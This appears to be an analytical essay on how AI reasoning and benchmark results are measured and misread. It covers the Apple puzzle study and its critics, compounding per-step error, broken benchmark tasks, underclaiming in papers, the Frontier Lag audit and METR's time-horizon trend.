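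Lawsen wrote the reply with Claude Opus and, according to The Decoder, later said he had meant it as a joke. *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral* (Kellogg, 2025) quotes him as saying that he had intended "obvious satire" and that readers couldn't tell it from a serious paper. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, was scornful of the people who kept sharing it. He was right about the token estimates, but an argument made as a joke can still be correct, and anyone can check that 32,767 moves don't fit into 64,000 tokens.

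Lawsen also reported that when he asked for a short program to print the moves for 15 discs, the models' accuracy was "very high", though he ran too few trials to give a reliable figure. Marcus replies that a model may simply retrieve such a program from the web, and Shojaee and colleagues compare writing one to using software in an exam that asks students to integrate by hand. These objections are fair because Hanoi programs are so common that writing one is poor evidence of understanding. A variant of the puzzle with an extra rule and no published solution would be a better test. Still, a model that writes and runs the program has solved the puzzle, so the claim has to be that models can't carry out the moves unaided.

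The instructions had smaller faults too. Lawsen quotes a Blocks World prompt that asked for the *shortest* solution, which is much harder to find, although the scorer accepted any solution. The revised paper removes that word from the prompt. The paper also prints Claude's reasoning about a tower of two discs, in which it finds the answer at once and then repeats it six times. Claude had noticed what seemed to be a typo in the goal and was trying to work out what it meant, so the repetition was not the pointless overthinking it looks like.

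### A boat for three

The most embarrassing objection concerns the River Crossing puzzle. With a three-person boat, it can be solved for up to five pairs of actors and agents, but not for six or more. The paper says that the team used a two-person boat for two or three pairs and a three-person boat for more. If the team did so throughout, it marked the models wrong for failing to solve puzzles that have no solution.

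Whether it did so is still unclear. In an appendix to the revised version, Shojaee and colleagues write that puzzles with six or more pairs need a boat that holds four, and that they removed those sizes because this changes the character of the puzzle. They don't say which boat they had used for those sizes. If it held four, the failures were genuine and the main text describes the experiment wrongly.

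Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran the puzzle with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and nearly the same prompts, using only crossings that have a solution. Gemini reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four. This can be done by repeating one pattern, in which two pairs row over and one pair rows back, until everyone is across after 197 crossings. Nobody ever leaves their own agent, so no crossing can break the rule. Gemini's success is good evidence that a model can follow a simple pattern accurately for a long time, but little evidence about whether it can plan. The hardest cases were four and five pairs in a boat for three, where few solutions exist.

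The impossible crossings matter less to the paper's conclusion than its critics suggested. Shojaee and colleagues answer that most of their models already failed with three pairs and a two-person boat, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 crossings. This is the paper's best evidence of a weakness in planning, because 11 moves are far too few for the length of the answer to explain the failure. In a printed example with only two pairs, Claude wrongly rejects some valid moves as rule violations, then misses a real violation at the third crossing and reports that it has solved the puzzle.

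But Gemini 2.5 Pro, another reasoning model from 2025, had little trouble with any of the crossings in a boat for two, so the failure Apple found with three pairs didn't apply to all reasoning models of that year. Chan found that even the weaker models did much better when he called the puzzle by a familiar name, such as "missionaries and cannibals". Sceptics can fairly take this as a sign that the models were remembering a solution, but it also means the failure depended partly on the wording.

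### One wrong move in a thousand

Because one illegal move fails the whole answer, even a very accurate model will fail long puzzles. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all *t* moves right with probability pᵗ.

| Discs | Moves | All correct at 99% per move | All correct at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
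| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 15 | 32,767 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the longest task that a model completes with probability *s*:

t = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps, and at 99.99%, about 6,900. An improvement that would hardly show on a test of single steps therefore lets the model complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

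Accumulated error explains why a model that knows how to solve Hanoi still fails on large towers. It also explains why including the algorithm in the prompt didn't help, because the models already knew the method and made mistakes carrying it out. Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out one version of this explanation, that the mistakes come from choosing tokens at random. They had R1 always choose the most likely next token, and it still failed at eight discs, where it had solved 18.2% of towers with the usual random choices. The experiment shows that unlucky random choices aren't the main cause, but a model without any randomness can still make mistakes that accumulate.

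A constant error rate doesn't fit all the results. Claude was nearly perfect at five discs. If "nearly perfect" means 95%, its accuracy per move was about 99.83%, and at that rate it should have solved about two thirds of the eight-disc towers. It solved almost none. R1's results fit better. A model that solves 18.2% of eight-disc towers should solve about 3% of nine-disc towers, so it would fail 25 times in a row more than 40% of the time.

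A constant error rate would also put the first mistake at about the same move in every large tower, but Claude got through more than 100 moves with ten discs and made a mistake before move 50 with twelve. Chan's observation may account for this, since a model that stops working through the moves will probably make mistakes sooner. Accumulated error also doesn't explain the failures on River Crossing, because a model that gets each move right 99% of the time would complete 11 moves about 90% of the time.

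### Why the error rate rises

Sinha and colleagues measured how accuracy changes over a long task that requires no planning. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. The best model in the first experiment, Qwen3-32B, almost always got the first sum right, but after 15 turns it was still correct less than half the time.

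To find out why, the team altered the record of the conversation. Even when the record contained no mistakes, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy. The more mistakes the team inserted, the worse the models did. Sinha and colleagues use the term *self-conditioning* for a model's tendency to make more mistakes when the record contains its own earlier mistakes. Larger models were just as prone to it, but models that reason before answering were not.

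That exception makes self-conditioning a doubtful explanation for Apple's results, because the models that collapsed there included reasoning models. The other finding, that reasoning models could carry out far more steps in one answer, is more relevant. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps, while R1 managed over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. Adding numbers is easier than keeping track of three pegs, so these figures can't be converted into numbers of discs, but they show that the length at which models fail can vary greatly from one model to the next.

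A sudden collapse can also come from small errors that grow steadily. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, studied long, repetitive tasks such as arithmetic and reversing a list. They suggest that a model is slightly inaccurate in picking out the relevant parts of the earlier text, and that these inaccuracies add up until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. Their formula has two parameters: a noise rate *r*, and a number *q* that counts the ways an answer can plausibly go wrong. When *q* is 2, the accuracy on a task of length *c* is

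accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

Suppose a model gets 99% of tasks right at length 100. If errors were independent, its accuracy would be about 97% at length 255 and 90% at length 1,023. Under this formula, it is 51% and 4% at those lengths. The model looks almost perfect on short tasks but soon fails as they get longer, although the way it works has not changed.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts and three models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and R1. It fitted most of the results well, and much better than assuming independent errors did, but failed completely on one task. A formula with two adjustable parameters can match many falling curves, so the fit alone doesn't prove the mechanism. Netrapalli also works for Google DeepMind, which made two of the three models. Still, the result undermines the inference many readers drew from Apple's graphs,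 that a sharp drop in accuracy means a model has stopped reasoning at that point.

### Splitting up the tower

To test whether long answers cause the failures, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, giving it the current position at each stage. In ten attempts per size, it still failed consistently from about eight discs. They conclude that the length of the output isn't the only cause, which seems right. They also conclude that the models have a real weakness in reasoning, which is less certain, because one wrong move at any stage still spoiled the attempt and errors could accumulate as before over the 255 moves that eight discs require.

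The failure in their second experiment is harder to blame on the test. They had two copies of Gemini take turns, and the pair began to struggle at four discs, a puzzle that can be solved in only 15 moves. The copies made mostly legal moves but kept going in loops without getting closer to the goal. This looks like a failure to keep to a plan, although the conversation between the copies may have caused it, since Gemini did better alone.

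*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) went further and gave each move to a separate model call. The harness collected several answers for each move and accepted one when it led by a set number of votes. It also discarded answers that showed signs of being unreliable. The system completed more than a million moves, enough for 20 discs, without a mistake.

The arithmetic of voting shows how this is possible. Suppose that a model is right 99% of the time, its attempts are independent, and only one wrong answer competes with the right one. The chance that the wrong answer gets *k* votes ahead first is

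1 / (1 + 99ᵏ)

With a lead of three votes, the chance of a wrong move is about one in 970,000, and the system would complete all 1,048,575 moves about a third of the time. With a lead of four, it would succeed about 99% of the time. Voting doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake about a position on every attempt.

A sceptic can say that the harness now does the planning. *LEAD* (2026), which studies recovery from errors in long tasks, uses a similar prompt that supplies a mid-game position and tells the model not to solve the whole puzzle. In Hanoi, a solver who knows the position and the last move needs only a short rule: move the smallest disc every other turn, always in the same direction, and on the remaining turns make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. Success in such a setup is evidence that the model applies a rule reliably, but large towers never tested much more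 than that. As Lawsen argues, each move in Hanoi is a trivial decision, so the number of moves is a poor measure of how much reasoning the puzzle requires.

The remaining disagreement is largely about whether carrying out a long procedure is part of reasoning. Sinha and colleagues distinguish the two and say critics have mistaken execution errors for an inability to reason. Marcus, who expects AGI to be as reliable as a computer, says a system that can't run a simple algorithm shouldn't be trusted with military strategy or molecular biology. The evidence supports his claim that the models of mid-2025 could not reliably carry out hundreds of moves unaided, but that doesn't establish a fundamental barrier.

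He agrees that bigger models might do better, but says nobody can tell in advance which size of problem will defeat a given model. Some of the models Apple tested did well with six discs and failed with eight. Anyone relying on a model for a long task should therefore test it at the full length, since good results on shorter versions are weak evidence.

### Broken tasks in standard benchmarks

Much more widely used tests have had similar faults. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 software repair tasks that people screened before release. A model changes the code, and hidden tests check whether it has fixed the bug. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions.

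The audit found faults in about 82 of the 138 tasks it examined. That is 59% of those tasks but only 16.4% of the 500 in the benchmark, and OpenAI had picked the 138 because models did badly on them. If the 82 faulty tasks rejected every correct solution and the others were sound, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. Near that score, a difference of a few points between two models could come entirely from the faulty tasks.

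OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, and said that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. Leaked problems raise scores and faulty tests lower them, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out. SWE-bench Pro, the harder set, also has faulty tests. OpenAI's audit estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. If the tests for those tasks reject everything a model submits, a score of 55% means that the model solved about 79% of the rest.

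FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, also had errors, even though mathematics benchmarks should be easier to mark. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. A wrong official answer does more damage than a misprint in a question, because a solver can often work out what the question meant. If the official answer is wrong, a correct solution scores zero, and no number of further attempts or improvements to the harness will change that. When several models independently give the same "wrong" answer, testers should check the official one.

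Faulty tasks also distort the results more as models improve. Suppose that 10 of 100 tasks are impossible to pass. A model that solves half of the sound tasks fails the other 45 along with the 10 impossible ones, so 18% of its failures are due to the impossible tasks. For a model that solves 95% of the sound tasks, that share rises to about 69%, because it fails only four or five of them. Anyone who cites such failures to show what the best models can't do should read each task first.

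### How a score can exceed the share of sound tasks

A model can score above 70% on a benchmark even if 30% of the tasks are broken. Some broken tasks have tests that are too lax and accept an incomplete repair. Others have tests that are too strict but can still be passed. For example, a hidden test may call a function by a name that the instructions never mention, so a correct repair passes only if the model uses the same name. It may do so because the name is obvious or because the original repair was in its training data.

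Suppose a benchmark has 70 sound tasks and 30 broken ones. A model solves 90% of the sound tasks, which gives it 63 points. Ten of the broken tasks accept almost any answer, and the model passes them all. The other 20 are too strict, and it passes five. Its total of 78 out of 100 is consistent with the audit's finding that 30 tasks are broken, and it doesn't prove that the model cheated.

The score is hard to interpret because 15 of the 78 points came from tasks that measure something other than skill. A model that has memorized more of the original repairs will gain more of those points than a model that programs better but has memorized fewer. The simplest remedy is to leave out the broken tasks and recalculate the scores, which testers can do without rerunning the models if they have kept the result for each task.

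Audits can also be one-sided. OpenAI looked at tasks that models often failed, which works well for finding tests that are too strict but poorly for finding ones that are too lax, since models pass those. Correcting only the overly strict tests raises scores. Because OpenAI sells models, readers have reason to want the successes checked just as carefully, ideally by someone else.

### Tests made from a model's mistakes

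Some benchmarks produce low scores by design, even when every question is sound. Their builders try questions on existing models and keep the ones that the models get wrong. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in 2025, is a well-known example. Its builders chose questions this way because a test that models already pass can't measure further progress.

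When test builders keep only the questions a model gets wrong, its low score is a poor measure of how much it knows. Suppose a model can answer 900 of 1,000 questions, and the builders keep the 100 it gets wrong. It scores zero on the test, although it knows 90% of the material. Another model that also knows 90%, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the first model's, would score about 90 out of 100. The gap between them comes entirely from the choice of questions.

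Experts may do far better than models on a test made up of questions chosen because models got them wrong. Choosing questions that experts got wrong could produce the opposite result. A fair comparison needs questions chosen without looking at either group's answers.

Keeping only the questions that a model fails also raises the share of faulty questions in a test. If 30 of 1,000 questions have a wrong official answer, a good model will be marked wrong on all 30. If it knows 90% of the material, it will also fail about 97 of the 970 sound questions. The builders then keep 127 questions, and the share with a wrong official answer rises from 3% to 24%. Expert reviewers can remove some of these, but few people can check the answers to the hardest questions.

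Chance can also distort a test built from questions that a model got wrong. If a model answers every question correctly 80% of the time, and the builders keep the ones it missed on a single attempt, the same model will score about 80% when it retakes the test, without having improved. Part of the first rise in scores on such a test may therefore come from luck. Trying each question several times before keeping it reduces the problem.

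When a test's builders throw out the questions that models answered correctly, a low score on the test is weak support for saying that models can't answer expert questions. Anyone who uses the score that way should also report how many questions the builders threw out. The test can still be useful for comparing later models that had no part in choosing the questions, as long as those models don't share too many mistakes with the earlier ones.

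## Old models and sweeping conclusions in research papers

Even a sound test misleads people if they apply its result to models that nobody tested. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, collected examples from natural language processing, the field that builds software for human language. *Underclaiming* means saying that systems can do less than the evidence supports. Bowman was mainly concerned with researchers who implied that the best systems of the day were much weaker than they were. The final version came out in 2022, before ChatGPT, so his examples are now old.

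### A 2017 result and its later citations

In 2017 Jia and Liang tested models on SQuAD, a benchmark in which a model reads a passage and answers questions about it. They wrote a simple algorithm to add distracting text to the passages, and this text fooled many of the best models but not people. Bowman compares the best model from that study with two later ones, on a scale where 100 means every answer matches the correct one.

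| Passages | ReasoNet (2017) | BERT-Base (2018) | XLNet-Base (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81 | 87 | 89 |
| First altered set | 39 | 64 | 69 |
| Second altered set | 50 | 72 | 77 |

In two years, the gap to a perfect score fell by about half, from 61 points to 31 on the first altered set and from 50 to 23 on the second. Yet in 2020 Linzen cited the 2017 study to support the claim that "current deep learning systems" behave unpredictably and unlike people when a test differs from their training data. The models in the 2017 study came before modern *pretraining*, in which developers first train a model on a lot of general text.

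Linzen may still have been right about the systems of 2020. XLNet lost 20 points on the first altered set, less than ReasoNet's 42 but still a lot, and Bowman knew of no results on these passages for models after 2019. Bowman objects that a test of 2017 models couldn't support a statement about the models of 2020, and this holds whatever the newer models could do.

Researchers who study models' weaknesses tend to work on old models. Bowman took a random sample of ten such papers from a 2021 conference. Five studied only BERT, and none studied a model released after the summer of 2019. The median delay between a model's release and the paper about it was nearly three years, and at another conference later that year it was two years. Ten papers is a small sample. The choice of model could matter a great deal. On one test of common sense, BERT scored slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa,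 a newer model that runs with almost the same code, scored 96%.

Bowman grants that careful analysis takes time and that using older models makes it easier to reproduce earlier findings. But when someone reviewing the literature compares the successes of the newest models with the failures of models from three years before, the failures can look so severe that the successes seem hard to believe.

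Papers can also cite an argument as if it were an experimental finding. Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, in the sense of a relation between language and the world outside it. Bowman accepts the argument under that definition, but points out that it doesn't predict how well such a system will translate or answer questions. Utama and colleagues cited Bender and Koller as if they had found in experiments that models exploit biased patterns instead of understanding the task.

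### Why underclaiming does harm, and why people do it

Some researchers may hope that stressing the limits of AI will discourage companies from using it harmfully. Bowman thinks this will backfire. A company that has seen its hiring software work has little reason to trust researchers who say such software understands nothing, and it may ignore their accurate warnings that the software is biased. This is plausible, though he gives no example of it happening. He also argues that people who underestimate today's systems will prepare too late for the effects of better ones, and that researchers can waste time on problems that no longer exist.

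In the first version of *When Combating Hype, Proceed with Caution*, Bowman explained underclaiming as a well-meant effort not to add to the hype about AI. One reader objected that academics underclaim in many fields, including some with no hype to fight. Authors benefit when the best existing method looks bad next to their own, and when their work seems to solve a serious problem. Many also copy citations without checking them. One of the papers Bowman criticised had cited the 2017 SQuAD result while presenting a new method to fix the weakness, so fighting hype was probably not the motive.

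A second reader gave the example of Delphi, a system for moral judgements. The paper's abstract compared Delphi's 91% with GPT-3's 52%, which was about chance. According to this reader, GPT-3 scored around 84% when its prompt included a few examples, but the abstract left that out.

Bowman replied that these incentives apply less neatly now that much of the field analyses models instead of building them, and that people keep reading when their motives are described charitably. But he conceded that his account was "a little bit too charitable". The later abstract says only that researchers underclaim "often in response to" hype. The objection seems right about papers that present a new method. For other papers, nobody has measured how much of the underclaiming comes from each motive.

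### Bowman's rule

Bowman proposes that anyone who describes a model's failure on a test should make three things clear:

1. what kind of model failed;
2. whether it is significantly less capable than the best current models for that kind of task;
3. whether someone deliberately set up the test to trick that model or a similar one.

A citation of the SQuAD study that follows the rule might read: "ReasoNet, a 2017 model that newer ones clearly outperform, lost 42 points on passages altered to mislead such models." Readers can tell from this one sentence that the finding is not about current systems.

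The rule deliberately covers only failures, as Bowman explains in a footnote. Developers usually make sure that a new model can still do what the last one did, but nobody tries to preserve its failures. A success from three years ago therefore probably still holds for today's best models, while a failure may not.

This is a good reason to worry more about old failures, but it doesn't justify being vague about which model succeeded. A success may have come from leaked questions, which would make it poor evidence about any model. A reader may also have access only to a cheaper model than the one that succeeded. Naming the model takes little effort, whether a paper reports a success or a failure.

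### An audit of 18,574 papers

Bowman's examples show that underclaiming happened, but not how common it was. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) tried to measure part of the problem on a large scale in *Frontier Lag*, an audit they released in May 2026 and revised in September.

Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, an open index of research, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched terms such as "LLM", "ChatGPT" or "Claude", and found 112,303 records. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read the titles and abstracts and kept 18,574 papers that tested at least one named model on an applied task and reported a numerical result. The audit concentrates on medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, with a category for everything else. In a separate check, they estimated that their search had caught about 60% of the relevant papers on two central topics.

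To measure how far a paper is behind the frontier, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. The gap for each paper is

gap = index of the best public model on the test date − index of the best model in the paper

Suppose a paper tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has 142 points, when the best public model was GPT-5, which has 150. The paper's gap is 8 points. Using the best model in each paper is generous to the authors, because many papers also test weaker ones.

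Gringras and Salahshoor could calculate the gap for 12,668 papers, and the median was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The middle half of the papers had gaps between 1.12 and 16.72 points. About one paper in six tested the best model then available. In papers from the first quarter of 2026, the best model tested was still most often GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024.

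The gap also grew by about 4.07 points a year. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over roughly the same period, so the models in papers improved about two thirds as fast. Bin Tareaf and colleagues, whom Gringras and Salahshoor cite, found a growing delay between models' release dates and publication dates in a separate set of 11,628 medical records. The two teams used different measures, so their agreement makes the trend more believable.

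Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate that 52.5% of abstracts (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%) state their conclusion about "AI" or language models as a class instead of the models tested. The estimated odds of such a conclusion rose by 23% with each year of publication. They did not judge whether each generalization was reasonable, so a paper that tested twenty frontier models counts the same as one that tested a single old model.

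Papers often left out details of the setup. Of 524 full texts on models with a reasoning mode, only 111 (21.2%) reported whether the mode was on. The figure for abstracts was 2.2%, but abstracts have little room for settings, so the full texts are fairer evidence.

Two of the other results depend heavily on definitions. One is the median difference of 12.63 points between the model a paper tested and a stronger one that its developer already had at the time of testing, where the two models were dated no more than 90 days apart. This figure can't be negative, because the team only included papers for which a stronger model existed. Most of these papers compare GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4, which are exactly 90 days apart in the team's table. OpenAI's release date for GPT-4 is one day earlier, and using it puts that pair over the limit and lowers the median to 8.54.

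Gringras and Salahshoor also found that, in fields where they expected a human comparison, 8.9% of papers had all three problems: a gap of at least 12 points, missing information about the setup, and a general conclusion with no human comparison. The share rises to 36.8% if either a general conclusion or a missing comparison is enough to count as the third problem.

### Do negative findings lag more?

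Gringras and Salahshoor did not find that papers with negative conclusions used models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones. They had predicted this difference before analysing the data, and it would be expected if researchers chose weak models to make AI look bad. After allowing for field, year and journal, the gap for negative papers was 0.29 points smaller, with a 95% interval from 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger, so they did not reject the null hypothesis of no difference.

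This null result is more informative than most because the interval is narrow. An extra lag of even one point for negative papers would lie well outside it, and one point is small beside the median gap of 10.45. The main doubt is about the labels, because DeepSeek labeled each abstract positive or negative, and its agreement with the human labels was slightly below the level the team had set in advance. Random labeling errors would make a real difference look smaller.

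The average may also combine opposite tendencies. In journals, negative papers had a gap 0.90 points larger than positive ones, but in arXiv preprints their gap was 1.72 points smaller. The team made 14 such comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons, so one or two of the differences could be due to chance, though the preprint result is far enough from zero that this is unlikely. All of these differences are small compared with the gap.

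The audit therefore does not support the accusation that critics of AI pick weaker models than its enthusiasts do. But an equal lag can still make the literature too pessimistic, for the reason in Bowman's footnote. If two papers test the same old model and one reports a success and the other a failure, the success probably holds for newer models too, but the failure may not.

### Guessed dates and automated readers

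The figure of 10.45 depends on a guess about when most of the tests took place. Only 18.4% of the full texts the team could read gave a test date. For the other papers, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed the test was 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. Because frontier models keep improving, an earlier test date usually means a smaller gap.

| Assumption | Median gap |
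|---|---|
| Tests took place on the day of publication | 14.84 |
| 90 days before | 12.63 |
| 180 days before (the main analysis) | 10.45 |
| 270 days before | 7.74 |
| 365 days before | 3.83 |
| Only the 746 usable papers that state a date | 3.52 |

The 180 days are roughly the usual time between a paper's submission and its publication. But researchers run their tests, analyse the results and write them up before they submit, so for journal articles 180 days is probably too short and the estimated gap too large. For preprints, which appear soon after researchers finish them, 180 days may be too long.

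Some papers state the test date, so it doesn't have to be guessed. Their median gap is only about a third of the main figure, but they may not be typical. Medical papers gave a date far more often than coding papers did, and authors who record the test date may also choose models more carefully. The smaller gap could come from more accurate dates, a different mix of papers, or both.

Unclear model names cause a similar problem. In 1,897 of the 12,668 papers, the best model was listed as "ChatGPT", with no version. The main analysis treats it as GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023. In 189 cases the full text named the actual model, and the assumption had made the gap too large in 119 of them and too small in none. If "ChatGPT" is instead taken to mean the best OpenAI model it offered at the time, the median gap for all papers falls to 2.21 points, but that assumption is too generous because many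 people used the free version. Leaving out every paper that mentions an unversioned ChatGPT gives a median gap of 7.49 points.

Gringras and Salahshoor checked DeepSeek's work against their own. Both read a sample of papers without seeing each other's answers, and they measured their agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They scored 0.76 on whether a conclusion was general, which met their target. They scored only 0.68 on which model was the main one, and their plan required them to stop and revise the method if they scored below 0.80. They disclose that they continued because the check they actually ran measured only whether a paper named any model. They later replaced individual judgement with a fixed rule that picks the highest-scoring model in a paper's list. Picking the lowest-scoring model instead would raise the median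 gap to 14.01, so uncertainty about the main model matters less here than the dates do.

DeepSeek labelled about 42% of abstracts as general, but in the human-coded sample it missed about a quarter of the general ones and wrongly flagged about one in twenty of the others. Correcting for these errors raises the estimate for sweeping abstracts to 52.5%. Where the two human coders disagreed, another language model, under Gringras's direction, had settled the label. Using only one coder's labels as the standard would give an estimate of 50.2% or 58.6%, depending on the coder, so "about half" is a fair summary.

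The median gap and the yearly increase both stay positive under every assumption the team tried, so the direction of the main result is robust. The size of the result is much less certain, so anyone who quotes 10.45 should also quote 3.52.

### Behind the frontier is not the same as wrong

Gringras and Salahshoor write that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". They reran none of the studies, so they don't know how many of the conclusions would be false for a newer model. A paper that tested GPT-4o in 2026 may have found a weakness that every frontier model shares. Someone who wants to dismiss its conclusion still has to test a better model, or at least point to evidence from a similar task.

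The paper also shows how small handicaps can multiply, using a worked example in which a score on SWE-bench Verified falls from 80.8% to 9.9% as nine parts of the setup get worse. Only three of the nine steps use measured scores, and in each of those the model changes too. Readers can't use this example to estimate how much a typical paper understates what AI can do.

The frontier is also the wrong comparison for some questions. Many patients, pupils and small firms use free or cheap models, and a study of what they get should test those. Gringras and Salahshoor planned to repeat their analysis with a frontier made up only of cheaper models, but didn't because they lacked past prices for each model, so nobody can say how much of the gap would remain in a comparison with models that ordinary users could afford. A study of a cheap model can still mislead if its abstract says only "AI", because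 readers with a better model will think the result applies to them.

### Checklists and expiry dates

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a checklist called VERSIO-AI. It has 13 items, including the exact model version, the test dates, the reasoning settings, the tools, the prompts, the number of runs, and whether the conclusion matches the evidence. They would have journals reject a paper without review if it fails any of three core items:

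- the exact name of the model version;
- whether the paper makes a claim about the frontier, about models in ordinary use or about one class of model, and whether the tested model fits that claim;
- whether reasoning was on, for models that have a reasoning mode.

This would take about two sentences in most papers. It is more specific than Bowman's rule, which came before reasoning modes and doesn't cover settings. However, it has no item on whether someone designed the test to trick the model.

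The test date should be a core item too. Gringras and Salahshoor had to guess it when papers left it out, and that guesswork is the largest weakness of their own audit. A companion document makes a missing test date or model version grounds for rejection, but they say they haven't yet reconciled the two lists. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) includes the date of access in its minimum requirements. That checklist covers a narrower field but has 81 authors, while VERSIO-AI has two and is still open for comment.

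A checklist improves what authors disclose, but it doesn't give them access to better models or keep a result from ageing. If the best models improve by 12.5 points a year, even a paper that tests the best model in the world will be 12 points behind within a year, and 12 points is the audit's threshold for failure.

Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, propose that every score carry an expiry date and a statement of what it covers and how strong the evidence is. A crowd-sourced rating might stay valid for weeks, a controlled study with human judges for months, and a mathematical proof indefinitely. After that date, the score counts as "uncertain, not disproved" until someone repeats the test. This is the right way to treat an old failure, because the passage of time is not evidence that newer models succeed.

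Many scores don't expire, though. If GPT-4o mini got 40% on a test in March 2026, that will still be true in 2030, but the inference from that score to "current AI" will go out of date. Gilda and Gilda argue for expiry mainly because test questions leak into training data, which makes high scores on newer models suspect but has little to do with old failures. It would be more useful to attach the expiry date to the general conclusion and tie it to an event, such as the release of a clearly better model. A fixed number of months will be too long when progress is fast and too short when it is slow.

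Gilda and Gilda have not tested how quickly scores lose their value, so their periods are suggestions. They also acknowledge that teams could rerun a benchmark just to renew the date. For claims of inability, such reruns would be welcome if they used a newer model. Bowman suggests better tools for repeating old analyses on new models, which would make this easier. Authors can help by publishing their test questions and code, or by giving them to a trusted tester if publishing them could leak the answers.

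### Rewriting one sentence

Gringras and Salahshoor describe an imaginary but typical study. Its authors test GPT-4o mini on medical cases, without examples, tools or web search, and write in the abstract: "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis." A version that claims only what they tested might read as follows, with invented figures:

> In February 2026, GPT-4o mini correctly diagnosed 66 of 150 written cases without examples, tools or web search. Doctors averaged 105 correct diagnoses on the same cases. We did not test any stronger models.

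The new version names the model instead of saying "LLMs", gives a success rate and a human comparison instead of saying "fail", and refers to written cases, which leave out examining and questioning a patient, instead of "clinical diagnosis". It also gives the date and setup. The exact model version and full prompt can go in the methods section. If the model has a reasoning mode, the authors should add whether it was on.

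The rewritten sentence is longer and less likely to make a headline, but it will stay true when better models come out. A journalist could still shorten it to "GPT-4o mini misdiagnoses most written cases".

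## Present failures and expected progress

Nobody can tell from GPT-4o mini's performance in February 2026 how a model released in 2028 will perform. People often rely on an argument from progress, which says that models fail at a task now but later ones will succeed. The argument has three premises.

1. Models have been improving steadily at some measured kind of task.
2. They will go on improving at about the same rate.
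3. The task in dispute is a task of that kind.

Even if all three are true, the argument can't refute a claim about current models. "No current AI can do this" describes the AI available when the claim was made, so later models can't make it false. Expected progress counts only against claims about the future, such as the claim that language models will fail at any scale, and against reading "cannot" as "never".

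### Is there a trend?

Most people who argue this way are thinking of METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled people to do software tasks, times them, and then fits a curve to each model's results. The curve has roughly the form

P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)ᵇ]

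where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *b* measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the data of early 2026, puts the recent pace at about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), up from threefold before 2024 (doubling every 7.6 months).

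Each measurement is very uncertain. METR (2026), in a note by one of the paper's main authors, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The slope is more certain because the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so it would hardly change if GPT-2 could manage tasks of three seconds rather than half a second.

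Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR timed a very small, biased sample of its own peers. This affects the horizons more than the doubling time. If the testers took twice as long as they should have on every task, every horizon would be double its correct length, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grows with task length is worse because it bends the trend line, and METR acknowledges in its note that most of the longer tasks have no timed human attempts. The recent acceleration is therefore less certain than the long-run growth. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the apparent speed-up of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

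Scores on ordinary benchmarks have risen even more abruptly. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score was about half a percent when ARC Prize released the games in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra, in the Standard harness, reached 62.7% in September. On Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, the best model solved about 5% of the problems in July 2025, and Astra solved 97.6% of a corrected version of the set in September 2026. Nobody can extrapolate these scores, though, because they stop at 100%.

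### Will it continue?

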